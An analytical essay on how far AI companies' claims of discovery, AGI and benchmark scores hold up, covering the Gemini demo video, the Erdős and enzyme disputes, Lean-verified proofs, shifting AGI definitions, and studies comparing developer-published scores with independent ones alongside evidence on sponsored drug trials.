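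A claim of discovery is false if the result is wrong or already known. A true claim can still mislead if it leaves out how much people contributed or how often the system fails. If a company ran 1,000 searches and announced the only success, it would be telling the truth about that search, but readers would expect far too much from the next one. Outsiders can often check whether a result is correct and new, but they usually need the developer's own records to learn the human contribution and the failure rate.

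### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a video in which the AI seemed to watch a person's hands and drawings and chat about them in real time. BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that the video had 1.6 million views and that Google admitted the model had not responded to voice or video. A Google spokesperson, quoted by Android Authority, said the company made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text".

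Google published the real prompts in a developer blog at the same time as the video. In the video, the model appears to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from a moving hand. According to the blog, it received three still photographs together, with a written hint that the person was playing a game. People had therefore helped the model by choosing the frames and writing the hints.

Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, insisted that the video was "completely real" and that Google had only shortened parts of it (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). That may be true of the model's answers, and nobody showed that Google had invented any. But no user could have had the conversation that made the video impressive. The embarrassment seems to have had some effect. When Google demonstrated a similar assistant in May 2024, it told viewers that it had filmed the demonstration in real time,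 in continuous takes.

### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists 1,103 problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with references to any known solutions, according to Sherwood News. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had helped find solutions to 10 problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 more. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both posts.

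Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that other OpenAI researchers deleted or revised their posts and acknowledged that the model had found existing work.

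Nobody disputed the solutions, but the claim failed because other mathematicians had written them long before. GPT-5's work was still useful, because it found papers that the maintainer of the main database had missed. Several mathematicians, including Terence Tao, said the lesson was that AI can be good at searching the literature.

The two posts suggest that the error began with careless reading. Weil turned Sellke's accurate "listed as open" into the inaccurate "previously unsolved". Commercial interest may still have played a part, since an executive whose job is to promote AI for science has little reason to doubt good news before sharing it. Rivals had a commercial interest too. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the post "embarrassing" and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made fun of it. The correction was convincing because it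 came from Bloom, who knew the problems and had no competing model to sell.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic's claim of September 23, 2026 is harder to judge. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

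The scientists had asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), agents worked for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions, with one agent carrying out each task and another reviewing it. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. One agent, reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, it counted the repeats and looked for similar ones in known systems and published papers.

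Anthropic named the system ART. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

Nobody has disputed that the pattern exists. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the repeats are highly active during infection and appear as separate short RNA molecules. In one virus, these molecules made up as much as 8% of the viral RNA after 15 minutes. But the researchers have not shown that the enzyme works and don't know what the system does for the virus, so the comparison with CRISPR is only about layout.

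Some biologists think this is too little to count as a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post arguing that spotting an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The history of CRISPR supports both sides. Researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, and it took 25 years to turn the system into an editing tool. The first observation mattered, but nobody could have known that at the time, and most odd repeats never lead to anything similar.

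The main dispute is over whether ART was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known of the repeats for more than a year. They had not published their findings, but they had shared unpublished work with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on it. He made these statements to The New York Times, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) collects them along with Anthropic's reply. Anthropic said that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team could not see those transcripts.

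Mestre and Anthropic could both be right. "New" can mean that nobody has published a finding or that nobody knows about it, and Anthropic's reply addresses only the first meaning. Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, and no one has produced an earlier paper describing the whole system, though Anthropic concedes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. But if Mestre's account is accurate, people had already noticed the repeats without the 950 agents. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems", although he could have meant the enzymes rather than the repeats.

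According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre later told CNN that the two findings were "essentially the same". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he couldn't prove that it had. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic implied. His dated drafts could show what he knew and when. An outsider would have to inspect Anthropic's training data to settle whether his chats reached the model, and so far the public has only Anthropic's own account.

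Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about how much people contributed. Its announcement limits the scientists' part to "the initial prompt and the lab work", which leaves out their direction of the analysis. The technical report describes a first phase without human intervention and a second in which, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei came closer to the technical report when he wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". People also chose the enzyme family and the database, and picked ART from the 19 reports. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas pointed out to CNN that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

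Readers can't tell how typical the result is, because ART was the most striking of 19 reports from one search, and Anthropic hasn't published how many earlier searches, if any, found nothing. The agents also ran on Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than the Claude model most customers use. Anthropic filed to go public 33 days after the announcement, so it had an obvious reason to prefer "autonomously discovered" to "found with expert guidance". The result is probably sound and interesting, but the wording exaggerated Claude's independence.

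### Proofs that anyone can check

The strongest claims of 2026 came from mathematics. On November 20 the number theorist Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge also works for Anthropic, Claude's developer, so there was good reason to be sceptical.

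Yet nobody had to trust Alpöge or Anthropic, because the proof was written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step in a Lean proof follows from earlier ones. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four tests that any AI-written Lean proof should pass. *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains how the Riemann proof met them.

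| What could go wrong | How people checked |
|---|---|
| The code proves a different statement from the one claimed | Alpöge used the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which many experts had examined |
| The code doesn't run in full | Dozens of people ran it, using about 100 GB of memory each, and all got the same output file |
| Somebody has hidden a changed definition or an extra assumption in the code | Volunteers restated the hypothesis in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the proof matched it |
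| Lean's kernel has a bug | Checkers ran the 61.6 GB output through several independently written kernels, one of which took under 28 minutes |

Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the two organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after the announcement. Their statement settles whether the result is correct. There is also no doubt that the result is new, since a proof of such a famous problem could hardly have gone unnoticed for 167 years.

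But Lean can't measure how much Alpöge contributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This sounds like real collaboration, but the account comes from one participant, an expert employed by the model's developer. Nobody yet knows whether an ordinary customer, or even another number theorist, could have got the same result from Claude.

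Earlier in November an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with less human guidance. The theorem means that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the start-up Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run. Its system used an Anthropic model that the public cannot buy, so the result was not typical of any product on sale. Lean also certified this proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also worked through and understood the argument.

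Individual successes can't show how often AI succeeds, because companies rarely announce failures. Counting solutions across a fixed list of problems is more informative, because the unsolved problems stay in the total. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on LessWrong by djbinder in December 2026, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

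Among the top 300 problems in the count, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the popular view that AI mostly finds counterexamples. People use that view to play down AI's results because a counterexample can disprove a conjecture without much theory, and a computer can search for one by trying many cases. The numbers in the count are too large to be explained by a few lucky results, but how often papers mention a problem is only a rough guide to its difficulty, and the count doesn't show how many attempts each success took or how much people helped.

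### What the sceptics got wrong

Some commentators drew much broader conclusions from the Erdős mistake. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, treated it as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was becoming less clear. She was right that Weil's claim was misleading. But three months later, as Tao reported at the time, AI systems solved Erdős problem 728 with little human help. A year after Olson's column, most mathematicians were following a stream of much bigger results.

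The mistake was to treat a false claim about what a model had done as evidence of what models would be able to do. Suppose a reader in October 2025 thought there was a 30% chance that AI would solve famous open problems within about a year. If executives were equally likely to make such blunders whether AI was close to that point or far from it, Weil's blunder should not have changed the estimate. Even if such blunders were twice as common when AI was far from it, the estimate should have fallen only to about 18%. The blunder was a good reason to check Weil's next post more carefully, but models' results on new problems were much better evidence for a forecast, and those results were improving quickly.

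Conversely, the proofs of 2026 don't make the claim of October 2025 true, and a company that was right about the Riemann hypothesis can still make an exaggerated claim about an enzyme.

### The Fields medallists' objection

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026, two months before the Riemann proof. They argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want.

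Mathematicians value famous problems partly because earlier attempts to solve them produced ideas that were useful elsewhere. When people solved these problems, a proof nearly always came with an explanation, because its author had to understand it first. An AI system can produce a proof without an explanation, and a company rewarded with publicity for solving a problem has little reason to fund the work of explaining the solution.

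The Riemann proof is much easier to check by computer than to understand. A kernel can check its roughly 17 million lines of code in minutes, but a person reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 5,900 working days, or more than 23 years, to get through them. Alpöge released the proof without an explanatory paper. Much of the code is presumably routine, and somebody may well extract a readable argument from it, as experts did for the Aaronson-Ambainis proof.

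None of this casts doubt on the theorems. The medallists objected to the companies' choice of target, so people who cite the declaration as evidence that AI's mathematical results are hype have misread it. The medallists have their own stake, since AI threatens the prestige of the work that won them their medals. But that is no reason to dismiss their argument, because anyone can assess it without knowing who made it.

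### Announcing AGI

A claim that AGI has arrived is much harder to check than a theorem, because the people who make the claim often choose their own definition of AGI. The table compares five statements by company leaders or their companies from 2025 and 2026.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Definition | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | OpenAI needed investment, and its contract with Microsoft depended on AGI |
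| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 | Matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields, uses any software a person can, and works alone for days or weeks | Anthropic needed investment and wanted the US government to adopt its policy proposals |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, March 2025 | AGI is five to ten years away | Shows all the complicated capabilities that people have | Google can fund AI from its other businesses, so it has less need to promise early success |
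| Sam Altman, OpenAI, February 2026 | OpenAI has "basically" built AGI or is very close | None given | OpenAI was still raising money |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, March 2026 | "I think we've achieved AGI" | Could start and run a company worth $1 billion | Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use |

Altman made the first claim, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, in a blog post, *Reflections*. The strongest case for it is that OpenAI had just shown large gains from training a model to reason at length, and the same general approach kept working for the following two years. But nobody can confirm the claim until somebody has built AGI.

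Anthropic's forecast, made in a submission to the White House, is the easiest of the five to test because it lists abilities and gives a date. As of early December 2026, the forecast period had begun but not ended. The best evidence for the forecast comes from mathematics, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be outstanding work by any human standard. The evidence from biology is less favourable, because the agents that found ART worked alone for 21.5 hours and noticed something interesting but did not work out what ART does. The forecast's phrase "most fields" is also open to dispute over which fields count and who would judge.

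Hassabis, speaking to journalists in London, used a much stricter definition. Its main merit is that a system can't make up for weakness elsewhere by excelling at mathematics, and current systems are still uneven. His forecast carries little risk for him, because nobody can declare it wrong until 2035.

Altman told Forbes in February 2026 that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then explained that he had meant this spiritually and not literally, which left no claim to test. The best argument for his original statement, taken literally, is that one commercial system could already write software, discuss medicine and draft contracts, and many people would have called such a system AGI ten years earlier.

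Huang was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had proposed the billion-dollar company as the definition of AGI. Huang argued that an AI agent might create a simple app that billions of people used briefly before it failed. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he said. This is a fair reading of the question, and the scenario isn't absurd, because small teams have built apps that spread that fast. But he then put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero, so by his own account the systems he had just called AGI could not do what he and his staff had done.

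The same contract gave Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, the opposite interest from Altman in early 2025. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that February, he dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and suggested watching for 10% growth in the world economy. Outsiders could measure that growth, but regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of electricity could hold it down for years after AI had matched people at most intellectual work.

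### How a movable definition protects a claim

Altman's statements over 13 months show how much a definition of AGI can change. In February 2025, in *Three Observations*, he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that could handle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". He added in a footnote that he did not mean to reinterpret the definitions in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. In August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". In December he suggested on the Big Technology podcast that AGI had gone "whooshing by" and that people should turn to defining superintelligence. Two months later he said that OpenAI had basically built AGI. Each statement is defensible alone, but no single result could have disproved them all.

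Choosing a definition of AGI after seeing the results has the same effect as choosing benchmarks after seeing them. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of meeting each of five reasonable definitions, independently of the others. It then has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of meeting at least one. A company that picks the definition afterwards can announce AGI about two times out of three, even though its system would probably fail any single definition chosen in advance. Real definitions overlap, which lowers the figure, but the company still gains by choosing afterwards.

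Sceptics can also exploit the freedom to choose a definition of AGI. If a system has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of five definitions, there is a 67% chance that it fails at least one, and a critic can insist that this is the one that counts. Critics can also change their definition over time, just as chief executives can, for example by first demanding a proof of a famous conjecture and later demanding a physical robot that can cook dinner.

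Setting a definition in advance would deal with both. One attempt, *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, October 2025), compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten kinds of ability, such as reasoning, memory and mathematics, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored a little under 60%, with almost no points for storing new long-term memories. People can object to the equal weights or the choice of abilities, but a developer that used this test could not announce AGI based on mathematics alone.

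The AGI claim that accompanied the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 would be easier to assess if OpenAI had committed to such a test beforehand. The model's 99.9% on a set of puzzle games is real evidence of one ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues would credit it, but they would still have to test the other nine.

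## How far published scores exceed independent ones

The disputed launches and claims described so far are the ones that attracted attention, so they can't show how much a typical published score exceeds an independent one. Measuring the typical excess requires many models, each scored on the same test by its developer and by an outsider. Of the two studies that have made this comparison, one found no significant excess and the other found an excess of 5 percentage points. A third study examined a related question, whether models do suspiciously well on the tests that developers like to publish.

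### Eight models on one science test

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test, with its own results for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models came out between 2023 and 2025. The p-value in the table is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Excess | Standard error | p-value |
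|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

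No model's gap came close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.05), and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by majority voting.

However, the study could reliably detect only large exaggerations. A gap is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1. The study would miss inflation of exactly that size half the time, because chance would push the measured gap below the threshold as often as above it. To be detected four times out of five, inflation would have to reach 2.8 standard errors, or between 5.6 and 9 points, and companies often advertise leads much smaller than that.

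Pooling the models gives a more sensitive test. The average excess across seven models is 1.1 points. This excludes Mistral, which had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's score that the company had endorsed. If the models' errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 1.0 points. The 95% interval, about −0.9 to 3.1 points, includes zero but also an excess large enough to change the order of models in a launch table.

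Six of the seven published scores were higher than Epoch AI's. If each had been equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six would have been higher about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a small upward bias. A developer could gain about 1.3 points just by publishing the best of three runs, if the model's score typically varied by 1.5 points between runs.

The standard errors may be the wrong size for this comparison. They are about as large as chance in the choice of 198 questions would make them, but the developers used the same questions, so most of that error cancels out. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this test, so random variation between runs shifts its average by less than a point. The developer's own error is a larger unknown, since a company that ran the test only once could easily be a point or two off in either direction. Comparing answers question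 by question would reveal smaller exaggerations, but developers would have to publish the individual answers.

Epoch AI took only one model from each developer, which also left out at least one large gap it had found itself. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, with an uncertainty of about 3 points. Epoch AI blamed differences in test settings but couldn't identify them, because testers often don't publish their prompts or the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers. The gap was wider than the 6-point range Epoch AI later found when it varied the prompt and settings for a different model. Nothing shows that Anthropic's score was false, but this gap suggests that a developer's score can differ greatly from an outsider's even on a simple test.

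### Donahue's 194 pairs

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) covers more tests and reports a much larger excess. Sam Donahue, a fellow at SPAR, an AI safety research programme, compared 194 pairs of scores from 15 benchmarks. In each pair, a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6.

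Donahue combined three existing collections of scores rather than running new tests. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, these were 5,031 independent scores from Artificial Analysis, 2,315 self-reported scores gathered by the website LLM Stats, and 353 scores of both kinds from Epoch AI. They produced only 194 pairs because most tests of a given model appeared in a single collection.

The collections also use different names for the same model, so Donahue had a language model group the names. When it was less than 85% confident of a match, it tried three more times, and Donahue accepted the match only if all three attempts agreed. Each pair was then graded gold if the model, benchmark and test method all matched, silver if one of these was uncertain, and bronze if the methods were known to differ.

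It isn't clear how many of the 194 pairs are bronze. SPAR describes verified pairs as having passed all three checks, but elsewhere it mentions discarding only pairs with different models or benchmarks. A bronze pair might compare a score the developer got using tools with one an outsider got without them. A gap between those scores would show that the published score doesn't represent performance under the outsider's conditions, but it wouldn't be evidence that the published score was false.

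Even a gold grade may rest on the language model's guess that the test settings matched, because the collections didn't always record them and developers' settings are rarely on record. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider had reported. In its database, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries contained only 16.6% of them.

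The published interval of about 1.5 points either way implies a standard error of about 0.8. Multiplying that by the square root of 194, the number of pairs, gives a standard deviation of about 11 points for the gaps. Chance usually adds far less than that to a score, so most of the variation must come from differences in test conditions, mistaken matches, or large exaggerations of only some scores. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, the developer's score would be lower than the independent one in about a third of the pairs.

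This spread may also explain a contradiction on the project's website. In the methodology page's example, the developer of MiMo-V2-Flash reported 83.7% on GPQA Diamond and Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%. The page calls this 0.2-point gap "typical" of the average excess, though the average is 5.0 points, 25 times as large. Both figures could be correct if most gaps are tiny and a few are huge. For example, if four fifths of the pairs had a gap of 0.2 points and the rest had a gap of about 24, the average would be 5.0. Hardly any pair would then have a gap near the average, and the important question would be what went wrong in the worst fifth. The site does describe the distribution as skewed toward large excesses, but the example may just be a mistake.

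SPAR also reports that an audit of the project found 27 methodological issues. The serious ones included a bias toward reasoning versions of models when choosing which variant to compare. If a developer's score from a reasoning version at high effort was matched with an outsider's score from a weaker setting, the comparison would show a gap that neither tester caused. The interval may also be too narrow, because many pairs presumably share a developer or a benchmark and so aren't fully separate evidence.

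Donahue found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. The home page gives a p-value of 0.29 for this comparison, and *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13. If the pairs were divided evenly between the countries, a difference of less than about 3 points would not have reached significance. The result is therefore evidence against Chinese developers exaggerating vastly more than American ones, but smaller differences remain possible.

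### Tests that developers publish and tests they don't

Neither comparison would detect a model tuned to a test or trained on contaminated data, because outsiders would also get the inflated score. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind offered a way to look for this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They reasoned that if developers tune their models to the tests they report, the models should look more capable on those tests than on others.

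They first needed a way to compare models that had taken different tests. They used nearly the same equation as CAISI did for its ratings, with a whole benchmark in place of a single task and an added slope:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The researchers chose the values of C, D and α that best fit the full data set of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

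To test for tuning, the researchers labelled a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it. They kept only benchmarks created since 2024, so that the two groups, nine with published developer scores and ten without, would be about equally hard. They then estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group.

Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher with published scores than with independent ones. The leading models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals between two and three months of progress. It would raise a score from 50% to 53% on a benchmark with a slope (α) of 1, and from 50% to 56% on one with a slope of 2.

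To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers randomly split the benchmarks into two groups 100 times for each benchmark used as the scale's fixed point, and measured the difference each time. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so random groups quite often produced a difference as large as the real one. The test was not very sensitive because there were so few benchmarks. Judging by the average p-value, the excess would have had to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to reach significance.

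The definition of "optimized-for" is also very broad. A single published score from one developer puts a benchmark in that group for every model, including models from companies that have never mentioned it. Publishing a score also doesn't mean the developer trained for the test. And a developer could train hard for a benchmark, do badly and never publish the result, which would leave that benchmark in the other group. All three problems mix tuned and untuned benchmarks within the groups, which would tend to hide an effect of tuning.

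Other faults could create a difference even without tuning. The benchmarks that none of the eight developers had published scores for include one set in the factory-building game *Factorio* and one that tests creative writing. A company that sells coding agents may have worked harder on coding than on either of these because its customers want code.

The method is also limited because its equation depends only on the difference between C and D. If every model gained equally from practice on a test, the best fit would make the test appear easier instead of the models better. The method can therefore detect tuning only if some models benefited more than others. This matters because the equal-practice experiment on older models, described earlier, found that practice had become common among newer models in general.

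Google DeepMind paid for the study and employs two of its five authors, so a developer under examination helped produce a finding that developers would welcome. The researchers published their code and reported the 0.12-unit excess plainly, so they probably did not hide a larger effect. But they also defined "optimized-for", and researchers with different interests might have defined it more narrowly.

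### Reconciling the results

Chance probably does not explain the difference between Epoch AI's average of 1.1 points and Donahue's 5.0. The combined standard error is about 1.3 points, so the two averages are three standard errors apart. Most likely, they differ because they cover different kinds of test.

The test setup usually matters much less on GPQA Diamond than on tests of coding agents. CAISI's score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, matched the published one on GPQA Diamond but was more than 6 points lower on SWE-bench Verified. If a third of Donahue's pairs came from simple tests with an average excess of 1 point, the rest would have to average 7 points for the overall average to be 5.0. Differences of about 7 points are common when testers use different harnesses.

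The choice of models may matter too. Epoch AI looked at the best model from each of eight prominent developers, and outsiders are almost certain to retest those. Donahue's pairs include models that attract less attention. A developer that expects nobody to check has less reason to be careful, though less prominent developers may also have fewer staff to run tests properly.

The 0.12-unit excess is compatible with either average, because overstating a score is a separate fault from tuning a model to the benchmark. A developer could tune its model heavily and report the score accurately, or do no tuning and publish its luckiest run.

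Work published since March 2026 shows why so few people have measured the gap, though its size remains unsettled. Reuel and colleagues assembled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported any result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. This confirms that large disagreements are common, but the count doesn't separate scores that were too high from scores that were too low, and the 5% threshold makes no allowance for chance. Results that came only from developers were rarest on safety tests, at 0.8%, and most common on tests of agents, at 15.1%, where the harness gives developers the most freedom.

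*The novelty exposed* (November 2026) examined 40 technical reports by developers of models that anyone can download, and only eight included any test by a third party. In 22 of the reports, the developers had copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other documents. Copying can make a score look better confirmed than it is, because the same number in three companies' tables may come from a single run.

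LLM Stats' *Benchmaxxed AI Models*, a commercial dashboard, compares developers' coding scores for 49 models with independent results and users' votes. The correlation is 0.79, so models with high published scores generally do well elsewhere, which makes those scores useful for a rough shortlist. But the correlation doesn't measure how much developers might all exaggerate, since it would be the same if every developer added 5 points.

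A larger version of Donahue's comparison should now be possible. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, compiled 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks and used 5,441 scores from Artificial Analysis as a reference. They wanted a better way to combine benchmarks into one ranking, but the same records could also be used to measure exaggeration. Anyone who does this will first have to deal with inconsistent testing methods. In one check, Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks because developers had tested their models under conflicting conditions.

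For now, a leading developer's score on a simple question-and-answer test is probably within a point or two of what a careful outsider would get. On more complicated tests the average excess is probably larger, but the estimate of 5.0 points is too uncertain to subtract from any particular score.

### Why a gap doesn't reveal a motive

Even a precise measurement of the gap would not show that commercial incentives caused it. A developer knows which prompt and settings suit its model, while an outsider may use the same ones for every model. If that explained the whole gap, published scores would be several points higher than independent ones even though nobody had tried to exaggerate. A gap of zero would not show that developers were unbiased either, because they could still have chosen benchmarks that favor their models or trained their models for the test.

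Donahue's comparison of countries can't show whether incentives explain why published scores exceed independent ones, since both American and Chinese developers have models to promote. Testing this would require comparing developers with more and less to gain, or the same developers before and after someone began checking their scores. Medical researchers have made both kinds of comparison with drug trials, where companies also test their own products and profit from good results.

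Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies found that it worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions, and their conclusions agreed less well with their own results than those of other studies did.

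Poor methods, as measured by the usual checks, did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most of these checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Similarly, an AI developer could meet every technical standard for running a benchmark and still publish a biased set of results.

But the review has the same weakness as a simple gap between AI scores. Companies may sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to work, in which case their results would be better even if they reported everything fairly. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the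 three trials with other funding.

With so few trials, chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in eight, so Oostrom combined many such comparisons. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial than when the same drug was tested against the same competitors without the manufacturer's involvement. The effect was larger among industry-funded trials, where a rival company often had an interest in the drug appearing less effective.

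Oostrom also traced most of the effect to selective publication. Sponsors were more likely to publish trials in which their drug did well, and adding unpublished trials removed most of the effect. Sponsored and unsponsored trials had similar patients, doses and lengths, and adjusting for these made little difference. An AI developer could similarly run every benchmark properly but withhold the bad results. None of the studies of AI scores could detect this, because they begin with the scores that developers chose to publish.

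*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, found a smaller effect with a similar approach. It compared trials that earlier reviews had grouped together because they addressed the same question. In the preliminary results, commercial funding multiplied the odds ratio by 0.90, where a lower odds ratio means a more effective treatment. If an independent trial found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, a commercially funded trial would typically report a cut of 28%. The treatments were not always identical, so this comparison is less strict than Oostrom's, but it covers much more of medicine.

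### Registering a trial before running it

In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after that rule, and smaller among registered trials than among unregistered ones. Other standards of openness changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

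Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found an even sharper change in 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Among trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000 onward only 2 of 25 (8%) did, and the researchers had registered all 25 before publishing. Twelve of the 25 reported a significant benefit on some other outcome, so researchers could have reported success in nearly half the trials if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

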